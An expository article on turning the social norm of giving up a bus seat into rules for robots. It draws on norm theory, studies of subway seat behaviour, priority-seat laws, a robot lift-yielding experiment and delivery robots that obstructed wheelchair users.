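# Encoding everyday social norms as rules for autonomous agents: the case of giving up a seat

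## What a social norm is and what it means to make a machine follow one

In many countries, people expect a seated bus passenger to give up the seat to someone who is old, pregnant or unsteady. This expectation is a social norm, an informal rule about what members of a community should do in a given situation. Engineers who want robots and other autonomous systems to share buses, hospitals and homes with people have to turn such norms into something a machine can act on. The seat norm is a good test case because almost everybody knows it and it involves much more than its one-sentence version suggests.

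When a bus stops, a competent passenger notices that someone has got on and is standing. She judges from the person's gait and grip on the pole whether they need to sit. If they do, she looks for a free seat nearby and, if there is none, catches the person's eye, half stands and offers her own. If the person shakes their head, she sits down again and does not insist. This takes a few seconds, and she might struggle to list the steps afterwards.

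"The Rules We Live By", the opening chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's (2006) book on norms, describes two routes to behaviour. On the heuristic route, cues lead a person to class a situation with similar earlier ones and follow a default rule stored in memory. On the deliberational route, people consciously weigh their options. They tend to do this when the consequences are serious, when they will have to answer for the choice, or when they feel tempted to shirk, as a tired passenger with a heavy bag might. A machine has neither route until somebody builds or trains one into it, and that requires some account of what a passenger is following when giving up a seat.

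### Two definitions

Bicchieri defines a social norm in terms of preferences and expectations. A behavioural rule R for situations of type S is a social norm in a population P if a sufficiently large part of P knows that R exists and applies to those situations. These people must also prefer to conform to R in those situations if they believe (a) that enough others conform and (b) that enough others expect them to conform. Belief (a) is an empirical expectation and belief (b) is a normative one. Some people conform only if they also think that somebody might reward or punish them.

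S must also be what game theorists call a mixed-motive game, in which the parties' interests conflict but all of them could gain by cooperating. The bus qualifies because a seated passenger would rather stay seated, but the practice of giving up seats benefits everyone who will ever ride with a broken ankle.

The most important word in this definition is "provided". The passenger is following a social norm if she would stay seated in a city where nobody else gave up their seat and nobody thought she should stand. If she would still stand, out of kindness or principle, she has a different motive, even though an onlooker would see the same movement.

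*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm with machines in mind, as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action A in a context C, provided that enough members of the community (i) follow the instruction and (ii) demand that others follow it. The norm's prevalence is the share of the community that follows it, and its normative demand is how strongly members require one another to follow it. The two usually rise and fall together, but demand sometimes persists after compliance has begun to decline, and people may widely follow a norm that they demand only mildly if following it benefits them.

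A social norm differs from a habit or a shared taste because people demand that others follow it. Many coffee drinkers take milk, but none of them insists that the next customer do the same, so Malle and colleagues class the practice as a common preference. Queueing for coffee is a norm, and other customers will probably object if someone walks to the front. Bicchieri makes the same point with tooth-brushing, which she would keep doing whatever she expected of others. A system that only counted what customers do in a café would find that they regularly take milk and queue, but the counts alone would not show which of these customers demand of each other.

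The two definitions differ on whether a norm can exist when people know it but do not follow it. Such a norm fails condition (i) of Malle and colleagues. Bicchieri allows for it because she separates a rule's conditional followers, who would conform if their expectations were met, from its actual followers, who believe that those expectations are met. Only the conditional followers have to be numerous for the norm to exist. She cites Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of reciprocity but went out of their way to avoid situations that would trigger them. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. An observer would therefore hardly ever have seen anyone obey the norm, even though nobody broke it.

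Passengers who look at their phones as the bus doors open may be doing much the same thing. An observer on that bus would count few people standing up, although most passengers might agree, if asked, that one of them should. Prevalence and demand therefore need to be measured separately, because a designer who measured only prevalence could conclude that there is no norm to encode. With that caution, the definition by Malle and colleagues is more useful for engineering, because it names an action and a context and attaches to them two quantities that can be estimated.

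### Laws, moral duties and values

Other kinds of rule can also require a passenger to give up a seat. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) sorts them partly by who enforces them and partly by what sustains them. An institution with recognised authority enforces a legal norm, typically through direct penalties such as fines. The community enforces a social norm, and the offender mostly loses standing. A moral norm rests on a person's own values, so someone can hold one that nobody around them shares, whereas a social norm lasts only as long as people believe that others keep up the practice. Conventions, such as walking on the right-hand side of the pavement, hardly need enforcement because breaking them causes the offender trouble, such as bumping into people. Staying seated causes the passenger no such trouble, so the pressure to stand has to come from other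 passengers.

Mellema and colleagues allow these types to overlap. A passenger may stand up because everyone does, because she thinks it right, and because a transport company has threatened to fine her. Rules also move from one type to another, and their wording tends to change when they do. When a social norm becomes a law, lawmakers usually replace the particular act with a desired state of affairs, which people can bring about in several ways. "Stand up for an older passenger" would become something like "passengers who need a seat shall have one". A robot following the second version might do better to ask somebody else to move, or to point out an empty seat at the back.

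Values such as fairness and dignity are broader still. They bear on many actions in many contexts, whereas a norm, as Malle and colleagues define it, is an instruction for one kind of context. A robot given only the value of respect for older people would still have to work out that, on a full bus, it should give up its seat to an older passenger.

Some researchers do not separate social norms from morality and convention. Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, uses "social norm" for morality, ethics and convention together because all of them encourage people to behave in ways that others can trust. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, do not strictly separate ethical principles from social norms because they find the border unclear. The narrow sense is still worth keeping for the seat norm because a social norm consists of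 expectations. If people expect something different of a seated robot than of a seated person, then the norm for robots is a different norm. A duty not to injure people, by contrast, would still apply to robots even if nobody expected them to observe it.

### Machine ethics

Building such competence into machines is part of machine ethics, which Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, describe as the effort to implement moral decision-making in computers and robots. They argue that ordinary product safety is not enough, because engineers often cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation, so the system must assess its own options. James Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes implicit from explicit ethical agents. Designers build the right behaviour into an implicit agent, such as a cash machine that pays out the correct sum or a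 device that warns pilots when the ground is near. An explicit agent processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do, even where principles conflict. A robot that cannot sit down is an implicit agent, since it will never deprive anyone of a seat and needs no notion of age or frailty. A robot that does sit, and applies a rule about seats when an older person gets on, is at least on the way to being an explicit one. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that the difference may sometimes be only one of degree, and a robot with a single hard-coded seat rule falls somewhere in between.

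Designers can produce the behaviour in two broad ways, usually called top-down and bottom-up, names that go back to Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005). In a top-down approach, they start from a stated theory or a set of rules, such as a written account of when to give up a seat on a bus, and the system derives its conduct from that. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns from examples of what people do or judge to be right, such as many cases of passengers who did or did not give up a seat. Zhong and colleagues credit logic-based rules with transparency, since anyone can trace how the system reached a decision, but they add that people must encode all the relevant information by hand and that full implementations in real-life settings are scarce. Learned systems cope better with situations that nobody foresaw, but their decisions are harder to explain or justify. Hybrid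 systems combine the two approaches. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* recommends written principles for contexts where the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial. The core of the seat norm looks like such a context, but its edge cases look more controversial.

### The parts of a rule

A rule is a norm written so that a machine can apply it. It does not have to reproduce how passengers represent the norm in their minds, which nobody has established. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) reviews several rival proposals. People may store norms as sentence-like instructions, as models that guide skilled action, or as learned maps of what an environment rewards. Some norms may not be represented in individual minds and may instead emerge from recurring patterns of interaction. Bicchieri likewise offers her definition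 as a rational reconstruction meant to yield testable predictions, not as a description of how people actually deliberate.

Malle and colleagues begin from a compact notation:

C → 𝔻(A)

A social norm gives an action A a status 𝔻 in a context C, where 𝔻 may be prescribed, prohibited or permitted. Because the "if–then" of classical logic causes trouble in reasoning about duties, one proposal is to write the norm as 𝔻(A, C), a direct relation between the action and the context. The proposal also lets 𝔻 take intermediate values, so that the notation can express weak demands as well as strong ones.

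A usable rule must also state whom it binds and list its exceptions. Bicchieri defines every norm relative to a population, and some norms apply only to people in certain roles. Exceptions are circumstances in which the rule's condition holds but the action is not required. In Bicchieri's example, a norm of revenge usually lapses when the killing turns out to have been an accident. Kuipers goes further and holds that in practice rules always have exceptions.

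A designer could write every exception into the norm's condition without changing its logical meaning, but the condition would become a very long conjunction. Malle and colleagues doubt that contexts work that way. They think it more plausible that an agent combines many features of a scene into one estimate of how likely it is that the context holds. Keeping exceptions separate is also closer to how people talk, since people state a norm in a few words and mention an exception only when one comes up. It also lets a designer add exceptions without rewriting the rest of the rule.

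For human passengers, the seat norm then looks roughly like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | Any passenger who is sitting |
| Condition | An older, pregnant or unsteady person is standing nearby, and no suitable seat is free |
| Action | Stand up and offer the seat; sit down again if the person declines |
| Exceptions | The seated passenger needs the seat just as much; the standing person has already refused an offer or is about to get off |
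| Strength | A prescription that falls short of a legal duty; by how much is an empirical question |

Suppose a robot is in the seat, other passengers occupy the rest, and an older person gets on. The shortest rule for the robot would be "if an older person is standing, stand up". Nearly every entry in the table shows something this rule lacks.

Designers can supply what is missing in a natural order. They first need to ask or watch people, because the norm's strength and exceptions depend on what people expect. People's expectations of each other may not apply to a machine that does not get tired, so designers need to settle whether the norm binds the robot before they write any code. They can then write the rule in a form that a program can execute, followed by its exceptions and the cases in which it conflicts with another norm. To follow the rule, the robot must be able to tell from its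 sensors who needs the seat and recognise without prompting when the norm applies. After that, designers can compare the written rule with a system that learned its manners from people, and decide how much of each they want.

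## Finding out what people expect about giving up a seat

In CBS New York's *Hunter College Students Conduct Study To See If Chivalry Is Dead*, a reporter asked Edwin Rivera, a man from Yonkers, whether he would give up his subway seat for a woman. He said that he did, but not every time. He would certainly do it for someone elderly or disabled, "but if she looks healthy", he said, and shrugged without finishing the sentence. Most people would probably trail off at about the same point when explaining the norm. They know what to do in the carriage but have never had to put the conditions into words. A designer who wrote down only what they volunteered would end up again with the rule "if an older person is standing, stand up".

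The missing conditions have to come from other sources, such as studies of what passengers do and the signs and laws in which transport authorities have had to word the norm. Researchers can also ask people in better ways than the reporter did.

### Asking for a seat in New York

The best-known experiment on subway seats began, according to Slate, when the psychologist Stanley Milgram's mother-in-law complained that young people no longer stood up for a grey-haired woman. Milgram, already notorious for his experiments on obedience, wondered what would happen if someone asked for a seat. In the spring of 1972, ten of his students went into the New York subway to find out. Luo (2004), in *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?*, interviewed several of them three decades later. The students had worked in pairs, one asking and one observing, and approached equal numbers of men and women and of riders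 under and over 40. None of their scripts mentioned illness or tiredness.

Milgram and John Sabini published the results in 1978, in a chapter called "On maintaining social norms":

| What the rider heard | Gave up the seat | Slid over to make room | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare request for the seat | 56% | 12.3% | 31.7% |
| A request, with the reason that the student could not read a book standing up | 37.2% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
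| A request, after overhearing two students discuss whether it would be all right to ask | 26.8% | 9.8% | 63.4% |

In a fourth version, the student handed over a written note, and about half of the riders agreed. The order of the book and the overheard conversation means little, because the samples were small (41 riders heard the bare request) and Luo nearly reverses the totals for those two versions. The gap between them and the bare request is much larger.

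Passengers seem to take a request for a seat as a sign of need. Milgram and Sabini explained the gap by arguing that riders who heard only the request assumed there was a good reason for it, such as illness. Mentioning the book ruled that out, and overhearing the conversation gave riders time to prepare a refusal. When a reporter for The Independent later made the bare request in London, 14 of 15 people gave up their seats. One of them said she had assumed that nobody would ask without really needing to sit.

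Milgram's mother-in-law had complained that nobody offered her a seat, but the students in the experiment tested a different norm by breaking it, under which subway seats go to whoever gets there first and strangers do not ask for them. When one student asked an elderly woman for her seat, she said that she could reasonably have asked for his, but that he was not getting hers.

The students' own distress may be the most useful result for someone writing rules. One feared she would vomit. When Milgram himself tried to ask for a seat, he could not get the words out at first, and once he had sat down he felt as if he "were going to perish". If healthy young people find it this hard to ask, a standing passenger's silence is poor evidence that the passenger is comfortable. In *Is The Priority Seat An Entitlement?*, Wan, a senior citizen, describes standing on a packed train in Singapore, hoping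 for a seat. He tried to catch the eye of the woman in the priority seat, which is marked for passengers with a greater need to sit. He chose not to ask her, so a robot that waited for a request would have left him standing.

### How often passengers offer unprompted

Pagnini, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected events and prosocial behavior*, addressed the mother-in-law's question more directly. On the Milan metro, a woman wearing a prosthetic belly boarded carriages where every seat was taken and at most five people were standing between the seats. She did not ask for a seat, and an observer recorded whether anyone offered her one before the next stop, two to four minutes later. Someone did on 29 of 77 rides (37.66 per cent).

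That figure is the share of rides on which at least one seated passenger made an offer. The share of individual passengers who offered must have been much lower. On the other hand, some passengers might have stood up a stop later.

On another 61 rides, a colleague dressed as Batman got on through a different door, about three metres away, and offers rose to 67.21 per cent. Pagnini and colleagues suggest that the odd sight broke passengers' routine and made them notice their surroundings, although they grant that a superhero may have made passengers think of helping. Of the 32 helpers they interviewed on these rides, 14 had not seen Batman. Passengers' idea of what one owes a pregnant woman is very unlikely to have differed between the two sets of rides, so the low rate of offers without Batman is a poor measure of how many passengers accept the norm. Of the 20 helpers interviewed on the ordinary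 rides, 10 spoke of the importance of recognising pregnancy, and six mentioned social norms, upbringing or safety.

British survey answers also suggest that more people accept the norm than follow it. In Anchor Hanover's *Poor "public transport etiquette" cutting off a lifeline for older people* (2019), 43 per cent of respondents admitted to not having offered a seat even when they suspected that someone needed it, and 67 per cent reported feeling guilty about failing to offer one. People do not usually feel guilty about breaking a rule they reject. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because Anchor Hanover houses and cares for older people and was campaigning on the subject. In Dhaka, older people whose accounts appear in *We do not go outside, though We want to* complained that the young no longer offer seats on crowded buses. Their complaint shows that older passengers there still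 expect the offer, but finding out whether young passengers think they owe it would require asking them.

For *The Impacts of Incentives on Seat Yielding Behavior on the Bus*, Baig, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 404 valid answers to an online questionnaire that asked people whether they would give up their seat in different situations. The answers depended on the respondent's own health, how crowded the bus was, how long the respondent would then have to stand, and who needed the seat. Respondents were more willing to stand for disabled people and pregnant women than for elderly people and children. They were predicting their own behavior, and the Milan findings suggest that people give up their seats less often than they predict. The answers are still a better guide than a field count to what belongs in the rule, because an observer cannot see health problems such as a bad knee.

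Field counts are also easy to misread. Hunter College students observed 5,000 New York subway riders and found that as cars filled up, a much smaller share of men than of women sat. The men may have given up their seats or never taken one. In *Helping behaviours of community members towards older adults and the related factors*, 32 of 441 people who had helped an older adult (7.3 per cent) had given up a seat or a place in a queue. That percentage doesn't measure how common the behaviour is, because nobody knows how many chances they had.

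### How authorities have worded the norm

Taiwan recently rewrote its priority-seat rule after much public argument. Under the 2013 wording, published by Taiwan's Presidential Office in *身心障礙者權益保障法修正第五十三條條文* (2013), the seats were for people with disabilities and "the old, weak, women and children". The current article, in Taipei City Government's *身心障礙者權益保障法* (2025), still gives priority to people with disabilities but replaces the other categories with "others with actual need". Both versions require at least 15 per cent of seats to be priority seats.

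Quarrels between passengers led to the change. In June 2024 a 25-year-old woman on the Taipei metro refused to give her priority seat to a woman of 80, saying she had just worked a 12-hour shift. An elderly man intervened, and the argument ended in an alleged assault. Metro staff told him that the seats were for "people in need", not only the elderly (Taipei Times, 2024). A week later another elderly man allegedly assaulted a young passenger who had kept his seat because, he said, he had diarrhoea. The health ministry had wanted for years to add people in genuine need to the list, but its drafts had stalled because they were bundled with more complicated changes, so the minister announced a separate bill (Taipei Times, 2024). Chang Mei-mei, deputy head of the responsible agency, said the old list might cause misunderstandings about who should come first (Taipei Times, 2024). The legislature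 passed the amendment on 15 July 2025, after continuing disputes, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan expands eligibility for 'priority seat' in public transport* (2025).

Singapore does not legally require passengers to give up their seats. When a member of parliament asked about legal requirements, Siow (2025), the acting transport minister, replied that the state "should not crowd out gracious conduct by legislating for every desired behaviour". His *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Policy Actions and Plans* also points out that passengers other than the elderly and disabled may need a seat. In Melbourne, passengers who refuse a seat to someone with special needs risk a fine, but only if they were asked for it. Given how Milgram's students felt about asking for a seat, a duty that begins with a request will fail to help many of the people it is meant for.

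Authorities also have to decide which passengers the rule binds. In 1999 the Japanese railway company Hankyu declared every seat a priority seat, hoping that passengers would offer their seats anywhere on the train. Passengers complained that people had stopped offering, and in 2007 the company brought the marked seats back. When everyone in the carriage shares the duty, nobody may act on it, so a robot in an unmarked seat would have to account for the possibility that no one else will offer.

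### Category or need

Taiwan's lawmakers had to choose whether to base the condition for giving up a seat on a category, such as "over 65", or a need, such as "cannot stand safely". Anyone writing the rule for a robot will face the same choice.

Categories are easier to apply because two strangers will usually agree on whether a man is about 80, and the seated passenger can tell in advance what others will expect. But a fit 70-year-old may stand more steadily than the person who gets up for him, and a young person having chemotherapy or dialysis falls outside the category. Hung Hsin-ping, of Taiwan's League for Persons with Disabilities, gave those two treatments as examples to the Taipei Times (2025).

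Need is closer to the purpose of giving up a seat, but other passengers often cannot see it, and each person judges their own. The woman after her 12-hour shift claimed a need, and so did the man with diarrhoea. If the rule depends on need, the seated passenger's needs count too, and two strangers have to compare theirs in a few seconds. Disability groups in Taiwan proposed badges for this reason. The new labels on Taipei's metro include a figure with an invisible need. But in FTV News' *Tensions remain after Taipei MRT priority seat redesign* (2025), a doctor argued that marking seats for "need" makes matters worse by turning a friendly gesture into emotional coercion.

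Some priority categories are not based on need. Priority seats in Thailand are also for Buddhist monks, who can presumably stand as well as other passengers. Age may also be partly a claim to respect. In September 2025, two months after the Taiwanese amendment passed, a grey-haired woman on the Taipei metro swung her bag at a younger passenger to get a priority seat, and the passenger kicked her. FTV News' *Two passengers get into physical fight over priority seat on Taipei MRT* (2025) reports that there were empty seats behind her, so needing to sit down cannot explain the quarrel. If many people in a community think that age itself earns the seat, a rule based on need alone changes their norm. A designer should find out what people think before assuming that such a rule only states the norm more exactly.

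A clear category does not end disputes either. Asia Business Daily's *Is a Priority Seat for Pregnant Women an Automatic Right?* reports that in Seoul in June 2026, a young man refused to give up a seat reserved for pregnant women when a woman asked him to, and a middle-aged man gave her his own.

For a robot, the most workable rule probably uses need as the condition and treats categories as evidence of need. The rule from the previous section then changes from "if an older person is standing" to "if a standing person appears to need a seat", with age as one sign among several. If a community also expects people to give up seats out of respect for age, regardless of need, the rule would need a separate clause.

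### Offers that people refuse

Some of the people the norm is meant to help do not want the seat. A rider quoted in TransLink's *Friday fun poll* (2009), on the Vancouver transit agency's blog, had lost count of how often people had answered his offer with "I'm not that old yet". In *How Often Do You Get to Sit Comfortably on Public Transportation?*, Richardson (2025) recalls that she was in her early sixties when a young man on the London Underground first waved to offer her a seat, and that she looked behind her to see who he meant.

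Some health experts have advised people to think twice before giving an older person their seat, since standing is good exercise. MarthaFitAt55 (2017) objected angrily that this advice ignored the risk of a fall when a bus lurches.

These anecdotes don't show how often people refuse, but they are enough to settle one detail of the rule. An offer implies that the other person looks old or frail, which can hurt their feelings if it is wrong. But a missed offer can end in a broken hip, so it makes sense to offer on fairly weak evidence, in a way that is easy to turn down. A robot that jumped up and walked off would leave an older passenger no tactful way to decline. If it asked "Would you like to sit?" instead, it would also learn something about the passenger's need that it could not see.

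### Collecting the norms of a community

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose a procedure for gathering such expectations systematically. They write a norm as a list of five things:

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

This notation adds community S and prevalence P to the earlier context C, action A and status D, and uses force f to measure how strongly a norm requires or forbids an action. Force runs from −1 for the strictest prohibition, through 0 for mere permission, to +1 for the strictest requirement. For the seat norm in Milan, S would be the city's metro passengers, C a full carriage with a pregnant woman standing, and A offering a seat. The field study gives a rough idea of P, but nobody has measured f.

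The procedure starts with two kinds of experiment. In the first, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library or a restaurant and had up to a minute to type what one is "supposed to do here" or is "not allowed to do here". Few norms came up often, and those that did were mostly specific to one place. Of the 80 most frequently listed requirements (ten for each of eight places), 70 appeared for only one place. In the second experiment, 100 people saw a picture together with a series of actions and pressed a key to indicate whether each action was required (or, for some participants, prohibited) there. Agreement was far higher than in the first experiment, with more than nine in ten people recognising the requirements that the first group had listed for that place.

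People thus recognise much more of a norm than they volunteer, which helps anyone trying to get past Rivera's shrug. But participants also accepted about half of the requirements that belonged to other places, so a "yes" means little unless the same people have also had a chance to say "no" to something similar. Malle and colleagues also treat the share of people who say that a norm applies as an index of its prevalence, although their definition concerns what people actually do, so a designer would still want counts from real buses alongside the survey.

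The answers go into a Starting Norm Base, a table that assigns a force to each action in each context. The robot then plays what Malle and colleagues call a Norm Learning Game. Members of the community describe a situation and a task, the robot proposes what it would do, and they correct it. They may tell it that it has misread the context, missed a norm, or given a norm the wrong weight. The game takes place in text or virtual reality, where mistakes harm nobody. The planner, which chooses the robot's actions, receives a penalty for each norm it violates but no reward for complying, since otherwise it could collect endless reward for all the prohibitions it was not breaking. Efficiency is also a norm, with a mild force of perhaps 0.3. A seated robot would then stay seated to save energy only if passengers' demand that it offer its seat had a force below 0.3.

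None of the eight places was a bus, and in 2020 a full test of the method was still to come. Applied to the seat norm, it would need pictures or short descriptions that differ in one feature at a time, and questions like these:

- Which seated passengers should offer? Does it matter if the seat is marked, or if someone else is sitting closer?
- For whom? Show the same standing person at 60, 70 and 80, then with a stick, a visible pregnancy or heavy shopping.
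- Does the answer change if there is a free seat at the back, or if the person is getting off at the next stop?
- What should the passenger do: ask, stand up without a word, or find another seat for the person?
- What excuses someone who stays seated? Try a leg in plaster, a 12-hour shift and an illness that nobody can see.
- Is the offer "suggested" or "required", and what would you think of someone who did not make it?
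- If you were the one standing, would you want the offer, and how should it be worded?

The last question is mainly for older, pregnant and disabled passengers, and a general sample of riders may include very few of them. Their answers may also show that the existing norm treats some people unfairly, in which case a robot with rules based on what most riders expect would repeat that unfairness.

In the game, the players might describe a full bus, a robot in a seat by the door and a man of about 75 getting on. If the robot proposes to stand up and move away, one player might object that it should ask the man first, which adds an action to the norm base. Another might point out that he is carrying a folding stool, which changes the context. A third might ask why a robot is occupying a seat at all, an objection the robot could not have learned from questions about human passengers.

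## Deciding whether and how the norm applies to a machine

Unlike a human passenger, a robot loses almost nothing by giving up its seat. Most of the reasons that excuse a seated person, such as a bad knee or a 12-hour shift, don't apply to it. If designers copied the human rule unchanged, they would give the robot excuses meant for people who are tired or in pain.

A better starting point is the norm's purpose, which is to move scarce seats on a full bus towards the people who need them most. That purpose still makes sense when one of the passengers is a machine, but what follows from it depends on what the machine is doing on the bus.

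### Four machines

Under the human norm, a seated passenger should offer their seat to someone who clearly needs it more. A seated robot has almost no need to sit, so practically anyone who would like the seat needs it more, including a healthy student with a heavy bag. The condition from the previous section, "if a standing person appears to need a seat", is therefore too narrow for a robot. "If anyone is standing who might like to sit" is closer. Frailty matters only when several people are standing and the robot has to decide whom to ask first.

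This wider rule also spares people's feelings, since a robot that gets up for everybody doesn't imply that anybody looks old. Better still, the robot could stay off the seats while the bus is filling, so that nobody has to accept a favour. However, some robots may be so unsteady when the bus brakes that they endanger the people around them unless they sit, and those people's safety would then justify the robot keeping its seat. A standing robot also takes up floor space, and if it rolls into the wheelchair bay, it takes space from wheelchair users instead of from people who need seats.

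When a robot accompanies a frail person, only the person has a claim to a seat. The robot can ask other passengers on that person's behalf, without the discomfort that Milgram's students found almost unbearable. It should get the person's agreement first, because some people would rather stand than have a robot announce their frailty to the carriage. It also shouldn't ask somebody worse off to give up a seat, though this may be hard to arrange because whoever bought the robot did so to look after one person. Robots of roughly this kind already exist. Global Times' *Shenzhen Metro launches AI-powered robotic 'guide dog' for visually impaired passengers* (2025) describes one called Xiaosuan, which began trial operations at a metro interchange in December 2025. It helped 87 passengers in a six-month pilot without a safety incident, according to Shenzhen Government Online, and the metro has bought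 five more.

A driverless bus has no seat to give up, but it can reduce passengers' need for one. Much of the danger in standing comes from braking and pulling away. If the bus waits until an unsteady passenger has sat down or taken hold of a rail, and then pulls away gently, it protects people who are never offered a seat. This delays the other passengers by a few seconds at each stop. Allocating seats is more delicate, because the bus would be deciding who sits where, and its decision would be harder to decline than a neighbour's offer. Letting passengers register a need in advance could, however, help those whose illness nobody can see.

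When a robot competes with people for a lift or a stretch of pavement, it matters most who has another way through. Most people can take the stairs or step off the kerb, but a wheelchair user often can't. The robot needs nothing for itself, but somebody is waiting for what it carries. If it is carrying blood to an operating theatre, the patient's need may well outrank that of a visitor going to lunch. An errand can therefore give a robot a claim to the lift or pavement, but hardly ever to a bus seat, because sitting down doesn't get it anywhere sooner.

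### Asking people what a robot should do at a lift

Researchers in the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that tries to involve the public in robot design, asked a small group of people about the lift problem. As Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* explains, the robot could not share a lift with anyone for safety reasons, so either the robot or the person had to wait.

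AJung Moon, one of the researchers, described the pilot study in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). Eight people filled in an online survey about 12 versions of the encounter. The person was carrying nothing, carrying heavy things or using a wheelchair, and was either waiting for the lift or already in it. The robot's mail was either urgent or not, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. For each one, respondents ranked four things the robot could do:

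- yield, and say that it would take the next lift
- stand by the lift and do nothing
- refuse to yield, explain that its mail was urgent and ask the person to get out
- say that its errand was urgent and ask whether the person was in a hurry

When the mail was urgent, respondents preferred the robot to ask and thought doing nothing was the least appropriate response. When it wasn't urgent, they preferred the robot to yield and thought refusing to yield was the least appropriate. Neither the wheelchair, the heavy load, nor whether the person was already inside changed these preferences.

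The researchers then used the rankings to train a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms. A learning algorithm tried out responses to each scenario. It received the largest reward for the response that respondents had ranked most appropriate and the largest penalty for the one they had ranked least appropriate. Training continued until the algorithm chose the top-ranked response every time. At the lift, the robot matched the situation in front of it to the closest of the 12 scenarios and carried out the top-ranked response.

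The results were so clear-cut that a programmer could have written the rule found by trial and error in two lines: if the mail is urgent, the machine asks; otherwise, it lets the person go first. The method would be more useful where people's answers depended on several things at once.

Need can still be what counts even though the wheelchair made no difference, because a robot that yields to everyone already yields to wheelchair users, and one that asks gives them a chance to say that they can't take the stairs. Moon concluded that the ability to communicate and negotiate may matter more than principles that fix the decision in advance. Eight people are far too few to establish what a community expects, but their answers fit the argument from purpose. A robot in a bus seat is always like the robot with the non-urgent mail, so it should give way.

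### Robots on pavements

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue at the University of Pittsburgh. On the far side, a Starship Technologies delivery robot stood motionless on the curb cut, the short ramp from the road to the pavement. Ackerman writes in an essay on the website of NCDJ, a disability journalism centre, that the walk signal ran out, the robot stayed put and the traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. She forced her wheelchair up the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway.

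She told the student newspaper that the robots used the ramp as a place to wait before crossing, and the university suspended the tests, according to *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (The Pitt News, 2019). *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland Pa Sidewalks* (Government Technology) reports that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, had once been stuck behind an idling robot for three cycles of the lights. The tests resumed after Starship changed its software, and the service was running by January, according to *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (Axios).

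Waiting at the kerb until it is safe to cross is good manners in a pedestrian, partly because a pedestrian who sees a wheelchair coming will step aside. The robot waited as a pedestrian would but did not move aside. Girma (2020), who is deafblind and walks with a guide dog, described meeting a robot that she hoped would notice her and roll away. It stayed where it was, and the dog sat down.

A collision in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025 had a similar cause, if the company's account is right. Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter when he met a robot operated by Serve Robotics. ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) reports his account to the media company Storyful. He said that the robot kept blocking him, and that when he got past, it cut him off and stopped, so that his scooter hit it, and then it backed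 into him. Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025) quotes Serve's reply that the robot "came to a full stop after attempting to cede the right of way". Both accounts could be true. Stopping is sensible for a machine that might hit someone, but a robot that stops directly in front of a scooter hasn't given way to it. Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, and Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that it brought hateful attacks on him as well as anger at the company.

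Robots can also block a pavement together when none of them would block it alone. At the end of August 2026, a woman running in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots. Coco told ABC7 that several had rerouted at the same moment as they left their station (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). A rule about giving way to the person in front would not have prevented this, because the problem was how many robots set out at once and where they went.

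None of this shows how often robots get in people's way, since reporters hear about the bad encounters. In Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, the official in charge says complaints are rare in Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots. But people who step aside and walk on don't usually file a complaint. John Roberts of Chicago and his family had to dodge a robot on what he called "the one strip reserved for walking". He later started a petition to suspend the robots, which about 4,400 people had signed when MyJoyOnline published *'We had to get out of the way'*.

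### Robots on trains

In July 2025, 41 delivery robots travelled on the Shenzhen metro to restock 7-Eleven shops in its stations. Popular Science's *Robots in China are riding the subway to make 7-Eleven deliveries* describes a company video in which robots about three feet tall line up on the platform and wait for passengers to get off before boarding. The robots don't need seats, so the question of giving one up doesn't arise. Travelling outside rush hour also keeps them from taking standing room when people want it, which removes most of the need for a courtesy rule.

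That solution won't suit every robot. Al Jazeera reported that a humanoid robot named Edward Warchocki surprised passengers on a train in Poland by walking through the carriages, answering questions and posing for photographs. It runs on the Unitree G1, a relatively cheap Chinese platform. Many such public demonstrations still depend on human supervision or partial remote control, so a person may be deciding the robot's manners. But a humanoid can sit, and it travels when there are passengers to talk to. If such robots become ordinary passengers, somebody will have to decide what they do when the carriage fills up.

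### Whether to encode the norm at all

Coggins and Steinert (2023) doubt that following norms is a safe goal for robots. People follow many norms only because others expect them to, and those expectations may be unfair, outdated or privately unpopular. They describe seven problems with norm-compliant robots, all of which could arise with the seat norm.

The first problem may be who supplies the norm. If designers ask only one group, the robot will follow that group's habits everywhere, which Coggins and Steinert call norm bias. If experts choose for everyone, they are being paternalistic. A vote among users, though it looks fairer, allows a tyranny of the majority, in which 51 per cent can overrule 49. Most bus riders are neither frail nor pregnant, so the people the norm exists to help could easily lose such a vote.

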